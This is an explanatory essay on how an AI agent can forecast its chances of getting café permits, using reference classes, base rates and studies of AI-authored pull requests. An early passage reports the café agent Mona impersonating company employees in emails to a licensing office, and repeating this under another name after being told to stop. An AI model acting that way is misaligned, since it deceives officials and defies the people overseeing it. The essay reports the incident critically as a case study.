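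Mona began by analysing the lease and making a prioritised list of tasks from it, according to PYMNTS, which cites an Andon Labs post of 4 May 2026. A lease is a sensible place to start because it names the landlord, the permitted use and the payment dates. But it is an agreement between the landlord and the tenant, so it may not cover what the police or the traffic office will require.

The outdoor seating case shows two ways an application can depend on a person. One is identity. An AI agent can't have its own BankID, a personal identity document. The police website didn't require one, but the paper form has a field for the identity number of a company's responsible person. If the website has that field too, Mona needed to enter a human's details.

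The other is knowledge of the place, which Mona didn't have when it drew the sketch that the police sent back. If Mona had listed "drawing with measurements" under what to file, it might have asked a barista to go outside with a tape measure first.

The alcohol licence caused a more serious problem. Mona wrote to the licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name. The entry for who may file therefore has to cover every message about an application as well as the form itself. If only an employee may sign, the agent should list that employee's agreement as a step and wait for it.

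Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed Mona's repeated ordering mistakes to a limited *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When old orders dropped out of the window, Mona no longer had access to them. Approvals could drop out in the same way, so an agent should keep its list of them in a file and reread it before each step.

All of this evidence comes from one café, and much of it was reported by the company that ran it. Mona used Google's Gemini when it obtained the permits. By June, Andon Labs had switched it to GPT-5.5, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The case can help identify steps that an agent might overlook, but a principal can't use it to estimate how likely the next agent is to get a seating permit.

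### The officials' time

Software developer Simon Willison objected that officials and suppliers had never agreed to take part. He thinks such experiments need a human operator to oversee any outgoing action that affects other people. He had in mind Mona's sketch for the police and the emails headed "EMERGENCY" that it sent to suppliers to change or cancel orders.

One possible reply is that officials already spend much of their time on poor applications from humans. When Tillväxtverket, Sweden's agency for economic and regional growth, asked municipalities about several permit processes, they said that up to 95% of applications were incomplete when first filed. That figure is self-reported and the top of the range, but it suggests that returned applications are not unusual.

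The reply doesn't fully answer Willison. When someone forgets an attachment, the official can see that it's missing, but an invented drawing may look complete. An agent can also send far more applications than a café owner can, with almost no effort. Having a person check each application before it goes out would take the principal a few minutes and probably reduce the number that are returned, so it makes sense even for a principal who cares only about opening on time.

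### Looking for missing steps

People overlook approvals too. An adviser quoted by VASEK says many new owners are surprised by how many notifications and permits they need before opening. Tillväxtverket found that information about which permits a business needs is often missing or hard to find, and named this as a cause of incomplete applications.

Nobody seems to have published how often AI agents' lists of permits are incomplete. PermitGPT, the tool from the previous section that identifies permits for building projects, would be a good one to test. One likely source of errors is rules that change after a model's training ends. On 1 June 2026, Sweden stopped requiring businesses that serve alcohol to serve food as well. A flower shop and a clothes shop soon applied to serve alcohol, according to Dagens PS's *Bubbel bland blommor* (2026). Guidance from Malmö stad written under the old rule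 calls for a varied choice of dishes and a kitchen on the premises. An agent that relied on it would add a requirement that no longer exists and might advise the principal against a plan that is now legal. The agent should treat the list it produces from memory as a draft and check the date of every rule on it.

The easiest way for the agent to check its list is to compare it with an official one. On Verksamt, the Swedish government's business site, an owner enters what the business will do and gets a summary of the permits and authorities involved. The service is available only in Swedish, which a language model can read. The summary depends on what the owner enters, so the agent should include every feature the principal has mentioned, even small ones such as a security camera. The summary covers only permits and public authorities, so it may leave out the landlord.

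A call to each office can reveal what the checklist leaves out. The agent, or a person acting for it, should ask whom the office consults before it decides and what most often stops cafés from opening. In Stockholm, an honest answer to the first question would include the traffic office, which the agent could miss if it asked only whether the form is correct.

The agent should also search for similar projects that stalled. A news story about a café that has stood empty for a year will usually explain why, whereas owners who opened on time have little reason to write about a permit that gave them no trouble. The agent can then add any missing obstacles that might apply to its list. This search can't show how common an obstacle is, since ordinary openings rarely make the news, but at this stage the agent only needs to know that it exists.

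Some steps will still be missing from the list, so the agent should include an allowance for them. Past projects are the best guide. Suppose 20 similar cafés had each made a list like this one, and one of them was stopped by an approval it had left out. The agent would then multiply this café's chance of success by 19/20, or 95%, which lowers it from 46% to about 44%. Without such records the allowance is a guess, and the agent should show it separately so that the principal can dispute it. If the agent starts from the success rate of whole projects, it should leave the allowance out, because that rate already includes projects that failed over a missed approval.

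For the invented café, the finished list might look like this. All four approvals are required.

| Approval | What must come first | What is left to judgement | What a person must do | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's consent | A description of the café | Almost everything, within the lease and the law | Sign the agreement | Negotiate or look for other premises |
| Change-of-use permit | Landlord's consent and floor plans | Whether a café suits the street | Sign the application | Appeal or submit new plans |
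| Food registration | Company registration and a kitchen layout | Very little | Show an inspector the kitchen, if asked | Correct the problem and file again |
| Permit for tables on the pavement | A measured drawing and the fee | Whether enough pavement remains for pedestrians | Measure the pavement and be the named responsible person | Appeal or propose fewer tables |

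## Estimating one approval from past cases

Once the agent has listed the approvals, it needs a probability for each. It should start with how often the approver has said yes to other people's similar applications. If the planning office approved 24 of 30 similar cafés, the agent should begin near 80% and move away from that figure only for a good reason. Reading through its own application and finding nothing wrong doesn't justify raising the estimate to 95%, because most of the applicants who failed probably found nothing wrong with theirs either.

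Those 30 applications are a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which the agent takes its starting figure. The 80% is a *base rate*, the share of those cases that had the outcome. *Reference-class forecasting* means starting an estimate from recorded outcomes instead of from the plan. Psychologists and planning researchers developed it for quantities such as sales and building costs, so the classic evidence for it doesn't concern permits.

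### Correcting a first impression

The method goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which distinguishes information about the case at hand from information about similar cases. A publisher predicting a novel's sales knows something about its author, style and plot, and may also know how well novels usually sell. People rely mainly on the first kind of information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and neglect the second. Kahneman and Tversky blamed this habit for the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take.

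They proposed a correction in five steps, which in the publisher's case are:

1. Choose a reference class, such as novels of the same type.
2. Find out how that class usually does. Here the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for this novel. The publisher likes it and guesses 12,000.
4. Judge how predictable sales are. If the publisher could say which of two manuscripts will sell more 80% of the time, doubling that and subtracting 100% gives 60%, or 0.6.
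5. Move the guess towards the average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

A publisher who couldn't pick winners at all would have a factor of zero and should predict 4,000 for every book, while one who was never wrong could keep the 12,000.

Lovallo and Kahneman brought these steps to a business audience in 2003, but their worked example gets the last step backwards. Collins quotes the example at length in *The outside view*, a set of course notes. A studio executive expects a film to take $95 million, similar films average $40 million, and the correlation between predictions and results is 0.6. Lovallo and Kahneman move the guess 60% of the way to the average and get $62 million. The 1977 rule moves it 40% of the way and gives $73 million. Under the 2003 formula, an executive whose predictions were perfect would have to ignore them and use the average, so an agent should use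 the 1977 rule.

The same correction works roughly for a permit. On newer cancer trials, the best model Fezzi tested ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 72% of the time, which gives a factor of 0.44. An agent with that much skill should move 0.44 of the way from the base rate to its first impression, so with a base rate of 80% and an impression of 95%, it should report about 87%. Kahneman and Tversky call the ranking shortcut crude, and skill with cancer trials may not carry over to planning permits. Still, an agent that hasn't shown it can tell good applications from bad ones has little reason to move even halfway.

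The best-known example of the method comes from Kahneman's work on a school curriculum in Israel. Each team member wrote down how long the project would take, and all the answers fell between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar groups. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, but the curriculum was hardly used.

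The expert already knew all this when writing down an optimistic figure like everyone else's. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman concedes that the expert's informal survey fell short of scientific standards, but even a rough recollection of other teams was a better guide than a careful look at the plan. This is only one story, though, and Kahneman and Tversky wrote in their report that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedure.

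### Flyvbjerg's cost overruns

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the idea into government practice. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, after adjusting for inflation. Rail lines also carried about half the passengers planners had predicted. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that if the planners had merely lacked good data, some forecasts would have been too high and others too low, and the errors would have shrunk over time.

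For the UK's Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi collected past cost overruns for each type of project and worked out *uplifts*, percentages to add to a new project's budget. Of the 172 roads in the reference class, 80% overran by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32%, so a road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million.

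| Type of project | Past projects | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |

From August 2004, local authorities that wanted national money for transport projects had to apply the uplifts. The first recorded use was a review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, making about £320 million. The reviewers, Ove Arup, applied the rail uplifts to the £255 million and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts came from projects that had reached the decision to build, and the tram line had not. An agent can make the same mistake with permits if it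 applies the approval rate for finished applications to a café that is still only an idea.

The method changed the forecast in the Edinburgh case, but the paper doesn't show that the new forecast was more accurate, because it compares the new estimate with the promoter's estimate and not with the final cost. Flyvbjerg's argument that the method is accurate relies mainly on psychology. In one experiment, new students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked other students about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and those students' expectations were 20% lower, though still too high.

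Investors behave similarly. A group described in McKinsey Quarterly expected a return of about 50% from one investment, then found that this was more than double what similar past investments had earned. Again, the comparison shows that the forecast was out of line with past results, but it doesn't show what the investment went on to earn. Collins cites a more direct test by Lovallo and others, which found that a broad reference class gave better results in private equity than a few familiar analogies.

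*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016), which builds on Flyvbjerg's research, reports that planners had used the method in the UK, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland. Adoption is weak evidence of accuracy. A proper test would compare the final costs of projects budgeted with and without uplifts. Even that would be hard to interpret, because Flyvbjerg admits that people may spend a larger reserve because it is there, so a project could come in on budget after its contractors had used up the uplift. Permit forecasts avoid this problem as long as the official deciding on the permit never sees them.

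The uplifts are also based on fairly small samples. Only about seven of the 34 bridges and tunnels lie above the 80% mark, so a few unusual projects could move it a long way. Estimating the odds of an approval takes less data because the agent estimates only one number, the share of past cases that were approved, instead of a range of possible overruns.

In *Delusions of Success*, Flyvbjerg (2013) also faults Lovallo and Kahneman for underrating the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. A base rate can correct honest optimism, but someone who wants a project to go ahead can choose a favorable reference class. The Department for Transport made that harder by fixing the classes itself. Planners could use a lower uplift only if they had evidence that they estimated costs better than their colleagues had. A principal can similarly require the agent to write down its reference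 class before it looks up the approval rate.

### Counting the applications

For the change-of-use permit, a sensible class would be applications to turn a shop into a café filed with this planning office in the last three years, because the same officials decided them under much the same rules. Suppose the office's register lists 36 such applications.

| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 24 |
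| Refused | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 4 |
| Still pending | 6 |

The office approved 24 applications, which is 92% of the 26 it decided, 80% of the 30 that have ended in any way, and 67% of the 36 filed. An agent that reports "the approval rate" without saying which of these it means could be off by 25 points.

The agent should usually include withdrawn applications in the count. An applicant may withdraw because an official has warned that a refusal is coming, and a principal who did so would be left without a café, just as after a refusal. The agent can leave out a withdrawal if the file shows an unrelated reason, such as a family illness. Some applicants withdraw, change their plans and succeed on a second attempt. If the principal has the time and money to do the same, the agent should count each project once instead of counting every application.

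Counting pending applications as failures makes the rate too low, but leaving them out can make it too high if the office approves simple cases quickly and takes months over the ones it will refuse. It is safer to set a cut-off date early enough that nearly every application filed before it has ended, and to ignore all later ones, including those already approved. Suppose the six pending cafés were the only ones to apply in the last three months. Dropping that period leaves 30 applications and a rate of 80%.

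Choosing which cases to count can matter even more outside planning applications. If the curriculum expert had counted only teams that finished, the success rate would have been 100% instead of about 60%. The drug forecast described earlier began with the FDA's approval rate of about 85%. That rate would be far too high for a company about to start a trial, because it leaves out drugs that never reached an FDA decision. In Fezzi's data, only 75% of late-stage cancer trials ran to completion, and a completed trial can still show that the drug doesn't work.

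A planning register also leaves out people who gave up after an official discouraged them or a landlord refused, so the 80% applies to a café whose owner is ready to file. Landlords' decisions seldom appear in any register, so the AI agent may have to ask letting agents how many of their last ten café enquiries ended in a lease. It should ask specifically about failed enquiries, since people may remember successes more easily.

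Old cases can mislead too. In Fezzi's test, a forecaster that predicted every trial from the completion rate of earlier trials had a Brier score of 0.193. With the later trials' actual rate, it would have scored about 0.185, which means the earlier rate was off by eight or nine percentage points. If the planning office changed its policy on cafés last year, ten recent applications may be a better guide than a hundred older ones.

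### Turning a small count into a probability

With the count settled, the agent can add one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal before dividing. This is Laplace's rule of succession:

(24 + 1) / (30 + 2) = 78%

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, the agent had no reason to favour one approval rate over another. With 30 cases it barely changes the estimate, but with two approvals out of two it gives 75%, which is a much more sensible figure to act on than 100%. For the café, 78% is close enough to the 80% in the agent's original table that the table doesn't need to change.

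Thirty cases leave the office's underlying approval rate quite uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 63% to 90%. The agent should still report a single figure for this application, but it can add that the figure comes from 30 cases, so the principal knows that more evidence could change it considerably.

Often the closest cases are very few. Suppose the street authority grants 75% of applications for outdoor seating across the city, and the agent finds four cafés on the same street that applied, all successfully. Reporting 100% would be reckless, but ignoring the neighbours would waste good evidence. The agent can combine the two by treating the citywide rate as if it were a certain number of additional cases. If it chooses ten, they count as 7.5 approvals:

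(4 + 7.5) / (4 + 10) = 11.5 / 14 = 82%

The choice of ten depends on how much streets differ. If every street had nearly the same approval rate, four neighbours would add little to the citywide figure. If some streets nearly always got permits and others hardly ever did, the neighbours would be the better guide. Where *m* is the wider rate and *s* is the standard deviation of the true approval rates across streets, a common statistical model gives

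weight = m(1 − m) / s² − 1

A weight of ten corresponds to a spread of about 13 percentage points. A spread of 5 points gives a weight of 74 and an estimate of 76%, while a spread of 20 points gives a weight of just under four and an estimate of 88%. An agent that has figures for several busy streets can estimate the spread from them, after allowing for chance. Otherwise it has to choose a weight by judgement and tell the principal what it chose.

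The agent should also draw the four cafés from a list of everyone who applied. If it found them by searching street photographs for cafés with tables outside, their perfect record is no evidence, because a café that was refused a permit has no tables to photograph. The neighbours must also be comparable to the invented café. The pavement outside the invented café narrows at one end, and if none of the four has that problem, the agent should stay at 75%.

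### Adjusting for real differences

Every application has peculiarities, and an agent that has spent days on one will know them all. The agent should apply Flyvbjerg's condition for lower uplifts here too, and adjust its estimate for a peculiarity only if it has evidence that the peculiarity affects the result. It should be as ready to adjust down as up.

Suppose an official has asked twice about the café's extractor fan, and the agent is worried. It goes back to the 30 applications and finds that ten had a similar fan. Eight of those succeeded, as did 16 of the other 20. Both rates are 80%, so the fan is no reason to change the estimate. If only five of the ten had succeeded, the agent could have combined them with the overall rate as before, again using a weight of ten:

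(5 + 8) / (10 + 10) = 65%

That calculation would already include the effect of the fan, so the agent shouldn't lower the estimate further because the fan still seems worrying. It also can't repeat the calculation for every feature of the café, because with only 30 cases, one will soon look important by chance. The agent should first pick the two or three features that officials mention in their decisions.

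Single stories are especially hard to weigh correctly. Collins describes an experiment in which people chose between treatments for a fictitious disease. When a treatment with a 90% success rate came with a story about a patient it had helped, 90% of participants chose it, but only 39% did when the story was about a patient it had failed. An agent that has searched the news for stalled cafés may have read several such stories, but it should count each refusal as only one case, however well reported.

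### When reference classes disagree

The café's application belongs to many reference classes, including changes of use, cafés in former shops and applications on the same street, and each may have a different approval rate. This is the *reference-class problem*. The rules of probability don't determine which class is right, and making the class ever narrower doesn't help, because the only application that matches this one in every respect is itself.

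Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the trade-off with predicting a book's sales. Hardcover novels provide plenty of sales figures but vary widely. Books by the same author are more alike, but there may be only a few, and the new one might sell better or worse than all of them. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic could be the best compromise. Lovallo and Kahneman add that the obvious category may be the wrong one. A company planning a chemical plant with a new process may learn more from other plants with new processes than from plants that make the same chemical. The café's opening hours might matter more to the planning office than its menu. Who applies might matter too, if gatekeepers treat applications from AI agents differently.

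Suppose the agent finds these three rates for the change-of-use permit. The last column shows the café's chance of success if the other four percentages in the original table stay the same.

| Reference class | Approved | Rate | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes of use in the city | 450 of 500 | 90% | 52% |
| Cafés in former shops | 24 of 30 | 80% | 46% |
| All changes of use on this street | 2 of 4 | 50% | 29% |

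In the earlier lease example, signing made sense only if the chance of success was above 50%. Here the choice of reference class alone would decide whether the principal signs.

The Conversable Economist blog post *reference class forecasting an origin story from daniel kahneman* (2023) recommends more thinking when estimates disagree and treats agreement as a sign that the answer is about right. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the estimates come from reference classes that contain mostly the same cases. Disagreement is still worth investigating, because the cause is sometimes easy to find.

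The agent should first check whether the three rates count the same things. If the city's figure includes only decided applications and another 50 applicants withdrew, the comparable rate is 450 of 550, or 82%, which is close to the rate for the other cafés. Next, the agent can read the four files from the street. If both refusals were for bars that wanted to stay open until three in the morning, they are barely relevant to a café that closes at six. Combining the two remaining cases, both approvals, with the 80% rate, weighted as ten cases, gives 83%. The estimates from all three classes are then close to 80%.

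Disagreements between rates won't always be this easy to resolve. If the street's refusals had both been for ordinary cafés, the agent would have had to combine the two rates, giving (2 + 8) / (4 + 10), or 71%. It should then show the principal the range as well as the combined figure, and list any class it considered and rejected. Otherwise the principal can't tell whether the agent dropped a low rate because it was irrelevant or inconvenient.

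### Telling a model to start from base rates

A principal might hope to get most of this benefit by adding a line to the agent's instructions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea with 38 prompts, four models and 100 questions from ForecastBench, the forecasting test described earlier. A control prompt asked only for a probability. The Base Rate First prompt asked how often similar events had happened and told the model to adjust from there.

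The Base Rate First prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.011 in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models. That improvement could easily have been chance. In a simpler analysis the improvement was 0.016 and remained significant after correction for the number of prompts. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so even the larger improvement was only about 7%. A prompt that asked the models to reason in frequencies did slightly better, but it was also significant only in the simpler analysis.

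In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added two reasoning models, but no improvement survived the correction. Some prompts made forecasts worse. In the first study, one that asked for Bayesian reasoning, which also means starting from a prior probability and updating it, raised the Brier score by 0.030, a clear effect in both analyses. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the best. They also had to supply the base rates from memory, so the results show little about an agent that has counted real applications.

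Newer forecasting agents still get the same advice. *AlphaBet* (2026) prompts its agent to start with the "outside view", the base rate for the relevant reference class, so that a vivid story doesn't dominate the forecast. The advice is sensible, but a good result for the whole system wouldn't show how much this instruction contributed.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gave actual base rates to an agent that could search the web. For questions about data series, such as whether a share price would rise, the base rates had a negligible effect. Murphy attributes this to the agent finding better data through its own searches. Those base rates covered whole types of question, so they were more like a national approval rate than the record of one planning office.

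Base rates were nevertheless hard to beat. Murphy also scored a forecaster with no language model, which used market prices where they existed and base rates elsewhere. Of the four AI systems compared with it, only Murphy's was significantly more accurate overall. In contrast, in *SocietyBench* (2026), a test of forecasts about how social events develop, every language model scored 8 to 21 points higher on calibration than a baseline that gave the frequency of similar past events. Of the four models Fezzi tested on cancer trials, only DeepSeek's did worse than the base rate. Recalibration cut its Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148, which was better than the base rate's score.

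Since results vary this much, a principal should check whether the agent's past permit forecasts were more accurate than the base rate, and use the base rate if they were not.

Models seem to benefit more reliably from looking up information than from being told how to think. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 past prediction-market events, with and without tools to search dated news, read articles and run calculations. The tools improved the Brier scores of all 12. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.698 to 0.564, on a scale for questions with several possible answers where giving every answer equal probability scores 0.771. All the models still did worse than the market, whose prices they could not see. A planning register would give an agent more directly relevant data than news articles, but the study didn't test that.

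Models can also handle base rates well once they have the numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models problems that stated a base rate and the accuracy of a test. If a test is positive in 90% of cases where a condition is present and 10% of cases where it is absent, a positive result means the condition has an 8% chance of being present when the base rate is 1%, 50% when it is 10%, and 79% when it is 30%. Models that worked through the arithmetic in short steps came close to the correct answers. Asking models to weight several candidate answers produced an average error 2.75 percentage points higher than asking for the candidates alone.

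For the café, the agent should get the register, count the applications with a short program and show each step of the calculation. The language model is more useful for reading the files. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several numerical forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. According to the survey, language-based evidence is more valuable when past numbers leave out something that matters. Here, that could be the reason an official gave for refusing the bar down the street.

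## Adjusting for an applicant that is an AI agent

The planning office's 80% approval rate comes from 30 applications that, as far as anyone knows, were prepared by people, while the café's is being prepared by an agent. If the principal signs the form, an architect draws the plans and the office only checks them against its criteria, the agent's part hardly matters and 80% is a fair starting point. If the agent draws the plans and answers the officials' questions itself, the office's past decisions may not be a good guide to this one.

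Nobody seems to have published approval rates for permits that agents applied for. The best-measured case of agents seeking approval is software, where anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a *pull request*. The project's maintainers either merge the change into their code or close the request. Outsiders need the maintainers' approval, but many pull requests come from insiders who can merge their own work, which complicates almost every comparison between agents and people.

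### How agents' pull requests fare

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, compared pull requests from agents and people in the five projects with the most from both. They collected every request opened between January and June 2025 and removed those from conventional bots and those that people had written with AI. That left 1,059 requests from agents, almost all from a product called Devin, and 953 from people.

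| Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Overall, people succeeded twice as often as agents, but much of that difference comes from people who merged their own requests without anyone's approval. A café owner can't grant their own planning permit, so the approval rates, 35% for agents and 53% for people, are a better comparison. In another sample of 358 changes meant to make software run faster, the approval rates were 24% and 41%.

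Even the approval rates depend heavily on the project. In crewAI, outsiders approved 11% of the agents' requests and 72% of the people's. In airbyte, they approved 43% of the agents' and 10% of the people's, because people there usually merged their own work without asking. The published counts imply that outsiders approved about 44% of the agents' requests and 56% of the people's in the other three projects combined. After adjusting for the project, the size of the change and the author's formal standing, Qi and colleagues still found that the odds of approval for an agent's request were about a quarter of those for a person's. Nearly all the agent requests came from Devin, so that figure may not apply to other agents.

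One pair of requests in crewAI was almost a controlled experiment. Devin proposed deleting two redundant lines of code. An automated review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

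The quality of the code can't explain the difference, and bias may not either, since perhaps no person ever looked at Devin's version. An automated review was the only outside comment on 162 of crewAI's 283 agent requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a similar pattern in other projects. Of the agent requests that received a review, only 8% had purely human reviewers, compared with 25% of the human requests. This part of the gap shouldn't carry over to a planning office, which usually has to decide every valid application, but it could carry over to a landlord, who can ignore an agent's email.

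Larger studies show that an overall merge rate can be misleading. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. The rate ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, and that developer usually merges them. Copilot uses a bot account, so someone else has to approve the merge.

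*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks. It separated disclosed agents, identifiable from the request itself, from "silent" ones, which worked under a developer's name but left traces in the project's history. Projects merged 87% of the silent agents' requests, 79% of people's and 76% of the disclosed agents'. But silent agents tended to work in projects that accept more requests from everyone. Projects with silent-agent requests merged 86% of people's requests, compared with 76% elsewhere. Within the same project, silent agents' requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's, and disclosed agents' requests were 10 points less likely.

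Two other comparisons found lower rates for agents. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 57% of agents' performance improvements and 65% of people's, although the human sample came only from more popular projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study in which requests made with Claude Code did worse than human requests from the same developers in the same projects. That design at least partly controls for who submits.

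The gap in approval rates between AI and human applicants could have four causes: worse submissions, bias against AI, rules that bar AI applicants, and rules that gatekeepers changed because AI raised the number of submissions. An agent needs to know which of these applies because it can improve a weak submission but can't remove a gatekeeper's bias.

### Worse submissions or biased reviewers

The best evidence on quality comes from reviewers who didn't know who had written the code. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR measured the AI's results against that figure instead of 100%. Even after this adjustment,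 the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

Bias against AI can't explain those rejections unless the maintainers guessed that the author was an AI. But the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind today's best. The result is still a warning to the café agent, because its check that every box on the form is filled in is more like the automated tests than the official's decision. And given the 68%, a different official might have refused some of the applications in the planning register.

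Other evidence suggests that agents' work isn't always worse. Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 agent requests with human ones from the same project and period, and looked for six kinds of wasteful or poorly organised configuration. About 10% of the requests in each group introduced at least one of these problems, so the agents did no worse on this narrow measure of quality.

Experiments disagree on whether reviewers are biased against people who use AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each rate the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but engineers rated code lower when the label said its author was junior. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment at a Chinese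 technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas 98% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code.

An official who never uses AI may be more like the reviewers who penalised it. The Microsoft labels also named a human author who had used AI as a tool, so the experiment doesn't show how the engineers would have treated an agent acting alone.

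In surveys, reviewers describe caution more than outright refusal. Most of the 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they trusted AI-written requests less at first, but they gave largely similar technical reasons for ending a review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they would review AI-written work if it had a limited scope, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. The café's principal can offer all of these to a planning office.

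It is rarely possible to tell from reviewers' stated reasons whether a refusal was biased. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of the rejected performance fixes. Barrak and colleagues read 60 refused agent requests closely, and only four of the closures explicitly concerned the fact that an agent had done the work. A biased reviewer could easily give no reason or a different one, so the low number is weak evidence of fairness.

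### Bars and new limits

Some gatekeepers exclude AI applicants or attach conditions. AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, does not allow AI systems as authors and requires every paper to include a statement on AI use. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions to software projects and found that 67% required a high level of human involvement, 49% required disclosure and 43% made the human contributor accountable. Among 118 projects, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 22% discouraged AI contributions altogether.

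If only a person may file an application, one filed by the agent has zero chance of success, so taking a few points off the estimate would be a mistake. The restriction may not matter at all if a person files instead. The agent should therefore add the person's part to its list of steps, as it would for a website that requires BankID, and estimate the chance of approval assuming the person does it.

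A gatekeeper may also tighten its rules for everyone because AI has made applications easy to produce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 that limit each author to five papers and require a video of an author explaining each paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Despite the limit, the public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

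ICLR, a machine-learning conference, now lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but only one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field. A newcomer with three good papers can therefore submit only one, whether or not AI helped write them.

An increase in applications can lower the approval rate even if the rules stay the same. Suppose a conference has room for 200 papers. It accepts 25% if it receives 800 submissions, but 12% if it receives 1,665. Planning offices don't usually have a fixed number of permits, but they have a fixed number of staff, who may become less willing to help applicants correct mistakes as applications increase.

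People's applications are approved less often too. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 software projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. So if the planning office has recently been flooded with applications, its approval rate from two years ago may overestimate the current odds for people as well as agents. The agent should check whether the rules or the number of applications have changed, and count only cases from after the change if there are enough of them.

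### Changing the estimate

The best evidence would be the same office's decisions on other applications that agents prepared. Suppose the planning office's staff remember three such applications and approved two. If the agent counts the 80% approval rate for human applicants as ten cases and adds these three, the estimate is (2 + 8) / (3 + 10), or 77%. The cases should match this one in who signed and who answered questions. They should also include failures, which the companies behind the agents have little reason to publicise.

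Agent cases from other offices are less useful than human cases from other offices. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared agent and human pull requests in 280 projects. Projects differed more in how readily they rejected agents' requests than people's, with 2.39 times the variance. If permits followed the same pattern, a spread of 13 percentage points between offices for human applicants would become roughly 20 points for agents. A citywide or national rate for agents would then deserve the weight of about four cases instead of ten.

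The odds also depend on whether the office has dealt with this agent before. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance of performance fixes rose from 31–37% to 70% as an agent had more work merged in the project. Familiarity may have helped, but the rise could also come from projects continuing to use agents whose work they like. An agent applying to an office for the first time should not base its estimate on an established contributor's success rate.

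Usually there will be no past cases involving agents, so the agent should start from the human rate, widen the range around it and explain why. The differences found for pull requests give a rough idea of how far down to extend the range. If the human rate is 80%, subtracting the 10-point gap between disclosed agents and people in the same projects gives 70%, and subtracting the 18-point gap in approvals found by Qi and colleagues gives 62%. Neither correction is necessarily right for a planning office.

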